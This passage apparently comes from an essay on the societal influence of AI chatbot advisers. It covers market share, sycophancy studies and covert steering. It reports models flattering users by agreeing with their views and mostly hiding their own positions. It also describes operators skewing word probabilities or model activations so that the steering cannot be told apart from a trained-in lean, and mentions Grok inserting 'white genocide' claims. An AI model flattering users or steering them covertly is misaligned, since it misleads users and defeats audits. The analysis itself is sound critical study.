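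AI advisers have brought back very large audiences. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. How dominant OpenAI is depends on what one counts. In *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, Hale (2026) reported in June that more consumers were choosing Google's Gemini. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated ChatGPT's share at 46.4%, with 1.1 billion users, Gemini's at 27.7% and Claude's at 10.3%, according to Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026). These shares count users, so someone who uses two chatbots probably appears twice.

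Visit counts, by contrast, show ChatGPT far ahead of its rivals. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers web and app sessions on six chatbots in September, and none of ChatGPT's rivals reached 10%. The comparison leaves out Meta AI and Microsoft's Copilot, but it suggests that many people who have tried a rival still ask most of their questions on ChatGPT. How often people ask is probably the better guide to influence.

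Rival advisers with different leanings should partly cancel out, as the friends did, but a few large ones cancel much less than 100 small ones. If each adviser has an independent lean with standard deviation σ, the average lean across all users has a standard deviation of

σ × √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where each s is one adviser's share of use. With a σ of 0.14, Sensor Tower's shares give about 0.08 and the session shares about 0.11. A hundred equally popular advisers would give 0.014. Today's competition therefore removes somewhere between a fifth and a half of a typical lean.

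Competition between advisers reduces the overall lean less if their leans are similar. The three networks competed fiercely but still broadcast much the same news, because their journalists followed the same professional norms. AI developers probably train their systems on much of the same text, and the Oxford research on AI-edited posts found that several models tended to favour the same positions. If the leans of any two advisers correlate at 0.5, even 100 equally popular advisers would still have an average lean of about 0.10.

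The comparison with television is limited because a chatbot writes a separate answer for each user. Holbert and his colleagues had suggested that people may respond more to media they seek out than to media that come to them. Bennett and Iyengar replied that a large-scale pattern is unlikely if everyone draws a different message from the same source. This is a good objection to comparing chatbots with the evening news, but it is weaker when a chatbot has a habit, such as putting cost before safety, that could recur across millions of otherwise unrelated answers.

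The basic-income trial shows how hard it is to expose every user to a particular subject. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, a third of the treated participants had come across the subject. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story to the app's daily digest and conversation starters about money and the economy to its home page. Over the remaining three weeks, the share of treated participants who had come across basic income rose to 60%.

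Those additions did not themselves persuade people, and the control group also received them. But they led more people to talk about the economy, a kind of agenda-setting that a developer can do without changing its chatbot's answers.

### Advisers that follow the user

Users of the same chatbot may not all get the same lean, because many models tend to agree with whoever is asking. *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which five chatbots, now old, were given 333 opinions. The chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed.

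Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, measured how far this goes in six newer models. They gave each model 220 contested questions, each with two opposing answers, and first made it pick a side. Then, in fresh conversations, a user who leaned towards one answer asked for help thinking the question through. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, which the researchers converted so that a positive score meant support for the side the model had picked. If a is the score when the user leans towards that side and b is the score when the user leans against it,

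influence of the model's own position = (a + b) ÷ 2

influence of the user's position = (a − b) ÷ 2

A model that always sides with the user scores +4 and −4 with users on opposite sides, so its own position has an influence of 0 and the user's has an influence of 4. For a model that scores +3 and +1, these influences are 2 and 1, which means it adjusts to the user's position but still favours its own side with users on both sides.

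On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models mostly followed the user's view. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. Only Grok 4.6 tended to argue for its own side whatever the user thought. All six could argue either side at nearly full strength when asked, so Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences to training, whether or not the developers intended them.

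An adviser that follows its users pushes supporters and opponents of a policy in opposite directions. That may polarise them, but it gives the developer no control over the average opinion, which counts against the idea that a popular chatbot must shift a whole country's views in one direction. However, the users in this experiment always stated a lean, whereas the official who only asks what to do about her bridges gives the adviser no view to follow. The models were also most neutral on public policy and pushed their own side harder in the other domains, especially on moral dilemmas. A question about inspection methods may not look political enough to trigger the caution that a question about abortion does.

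Of the replies that criticised only the user's side, 85% didn't mention that the model had a position of its own. The share ranged from 58% for Claude Sonnet 5 to nearly 100% for Grok and Muse Glimmer. Users who got such a reply had little indication that another model might have argued the opposite.

Competition probably encourages AI companies to make chatbots that agree with their users. Bennett and Iyengar cite economists who concluded that rival newspapers cater to their readers' prejudices. AI companies have a similar incentive, since people trust flattering chatbots more and are more likely to return to them. Users can also replace part of the default with their own priorities by writing personal instructions, such as "always put safety first". But they have no reason to do so unless they suspect that the default has different priorities.

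### Influence that nobody directs

GPT-4o's summaries of protest movements moved readers to the left of those who had read Wikipedia. Nothing in the experiment suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted this. If its managers had hoped to make Americans more conservative, the same lean would have worked against them. An accidental lean can have large consequences, and the developer may be responsible for them, but it doesn't give the developer power it can use. For that, the developer would have to be able to choose the direction of the lean and keep enough users for the choice to matter.

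The distinction blurs once the developer knows about a lean in its model. A developer that measures the lean, finds that it suits its interests and leaves it alone has chosen to keep it, even though the company gave no instruction.

A deliberate instruction is a clearer case of control. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues use the episode to illustrate the fear that companies could change a chatbot's instructions to steer millions of people. It shows that someone who controls a chatbot's instructions can quickly change its output everywhere, without persuading editors or buying advertising. It doesn't show that the claims changed anyone's mind, and they were so out of place that *The New York Times* ran a column about them that month.

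A subtler effort would last longer, but the basic-income trial suggests it would also achieve less. Participants whose chatbot argued covertly rated it as slightly more biased than the control group did (by 0.12 standard deviations) and were slightly less willing to keep using it (by 0.11). Velez and colleagues conclude that companies face a commercial cost for manipulation. Their evidence is weak because it consists of stated intentions. The two groups used the chatbot about equally, but that is only weak evidence against a cost, because the researchers paid participants to have ten conversations a week.

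The trial tested one way of steering, an instruction to bring up a policy and argue about it. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* describes a less noticeable way. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and software can adjust these probabilities before the system picks a word. For example, a model might be equally likely to call a regulation a "safeguard" or a "burden". If an operator wants "safeguard" 65% of the time, software can multiply that word's probability by 1.3 and the probability of "burden" by 0.7.

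Outsiders can detect a skew in an AI's answers if they ask often enough. If the baseline is known to be 50–50, an auditor needs about 85 answers for an 80% chance of detecting a 65–35 split, and about 4,900 for a 52–48 split. Collecting that many answers costs little, but the auditor also has to guess which subject to test.

Detecting a lean doesn't reveal where it came from. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* includes a short proof that a suitable adjustment can turn a model's word probabilities into any others, as long as the model already gave each word some chance. A steered model can therefore behave exactly like an unsteered model whose training happened to produce the same lean, and auditors can't tell them apart however many answers they collect. So outside audits can establish influence, but establishing control requires the company's records or other access to its systems. One proposal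 is a signed, tamper-evident log of which model and settings produced the answers. This would prove what was run, but not that it was fair.

A company could also change the adjustment without changing the model's name, so auditors who tested the model in August might learn little about how it behaves in the week before a vote. Steering would have the most effect in that week, because persuasion fades.

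The paper is conceptual and presents no evidence that major developers do any of this, but the techniques exist. Pradhan and colleagues reversed the advice of two of the three open models they tried by altering the models' internal activity as they generated answers. It seems that a developer could steer covertly and might escape blame, but nobody has shown how much it would gain. The gain probably depends on the subject. An AI company has more reason to care about AI regulation or basic income than about abortion, and people's views on the first two are also less settled.

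### When the user is an official

An election combines millions of opinions, but an official may be able to order the sensors on her own authority. If her adviser gives a slanted answer, other users' errors in the opposite direction won't protect her bridges. But she can also rely on engineers, procedures and experience.

Experience may protect people from an AI's influence less than it seems to. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) argues that spotting a bad suggestion is a different skill from noticing that one's sense of the problem has changed. An expert can reject every suggestion and still be working on the problem the machine raised. Requarth cites German legal professionals whose sentencing decisions were influenced by the roll of loaded dice, and estate agents whose valuations were influenced by a manipulated listing price as much as students' were.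 The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the agents denied it.

His evidence on automated advice includes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without a computer that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers were worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the computer. In a more recent study, people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately.

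These results make it unwise to assume that professionals are immune, but they don't show that a slanted chatbot would change an official's decision. Requarth chose some of his favourite examples rather than a representative set, and six readers is a very small sample. Several of the studies concern a single misleading number rather than an answer that gives one consideration more space than another. None of them followed officials or executives as they used a chatbot in their own work. Requarth notes that no one has tracked scientists this way, and acknowledges that their training may give them some protection.

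Colleagues may be a better safeguard than expertise, provided they don't all consult the same adviser. Suppose the official and three of her staff each have a 30% chance of overlooking the cracks that sensors miss. If they work independently, the chance that all four overlook them is less than 1% (0.3⁴ = 0.008). If all four rely on one summary that has a 30% chance of omitting the cracks, the risk could be close to 30%, and having four people sign the file would give the department little more protection than having one.

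If 100 departments make unrelated mistakes, some will buy too many sensors and others too few. If their AI advisers share a tendency to emphasise cost, all 100 departments could dismiss their inspectors within the same few years, and the country might then struggle to hire inspectors again. This could happen without a developer wanting it. A shared tendency affects everyone who asks a similar question, but to control one particular decision, a developer would need to know who was asking and why.

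Procedures can correct for a lean that nobody notices. A tender form that requires separate evidence on missed cracks brings safety back into the decision even if the adviser barely mentioned it. The protection disappears if officials let the same adviser fill in the form and nobody checks the result. The Home Office's record on such checks is not encouraging, since its experts reviewed few of its AI-generated asylum summaries.

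Procurement also creates a commercial motive for steering. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* considers an adviser whose operator takes undisclosed payments to make one company's products appear first, or to pair them more often with words such as "reliable". Before signing a contract, a department could test for this by asking the adviser many times to compare supplier A with supplier B, and as many times to compare B with A, using the same facts about each. If the adviser favours A regardless of the order, and the facts don't justify it, the department has found a bias, though it would not know whether anyone had paid for it.
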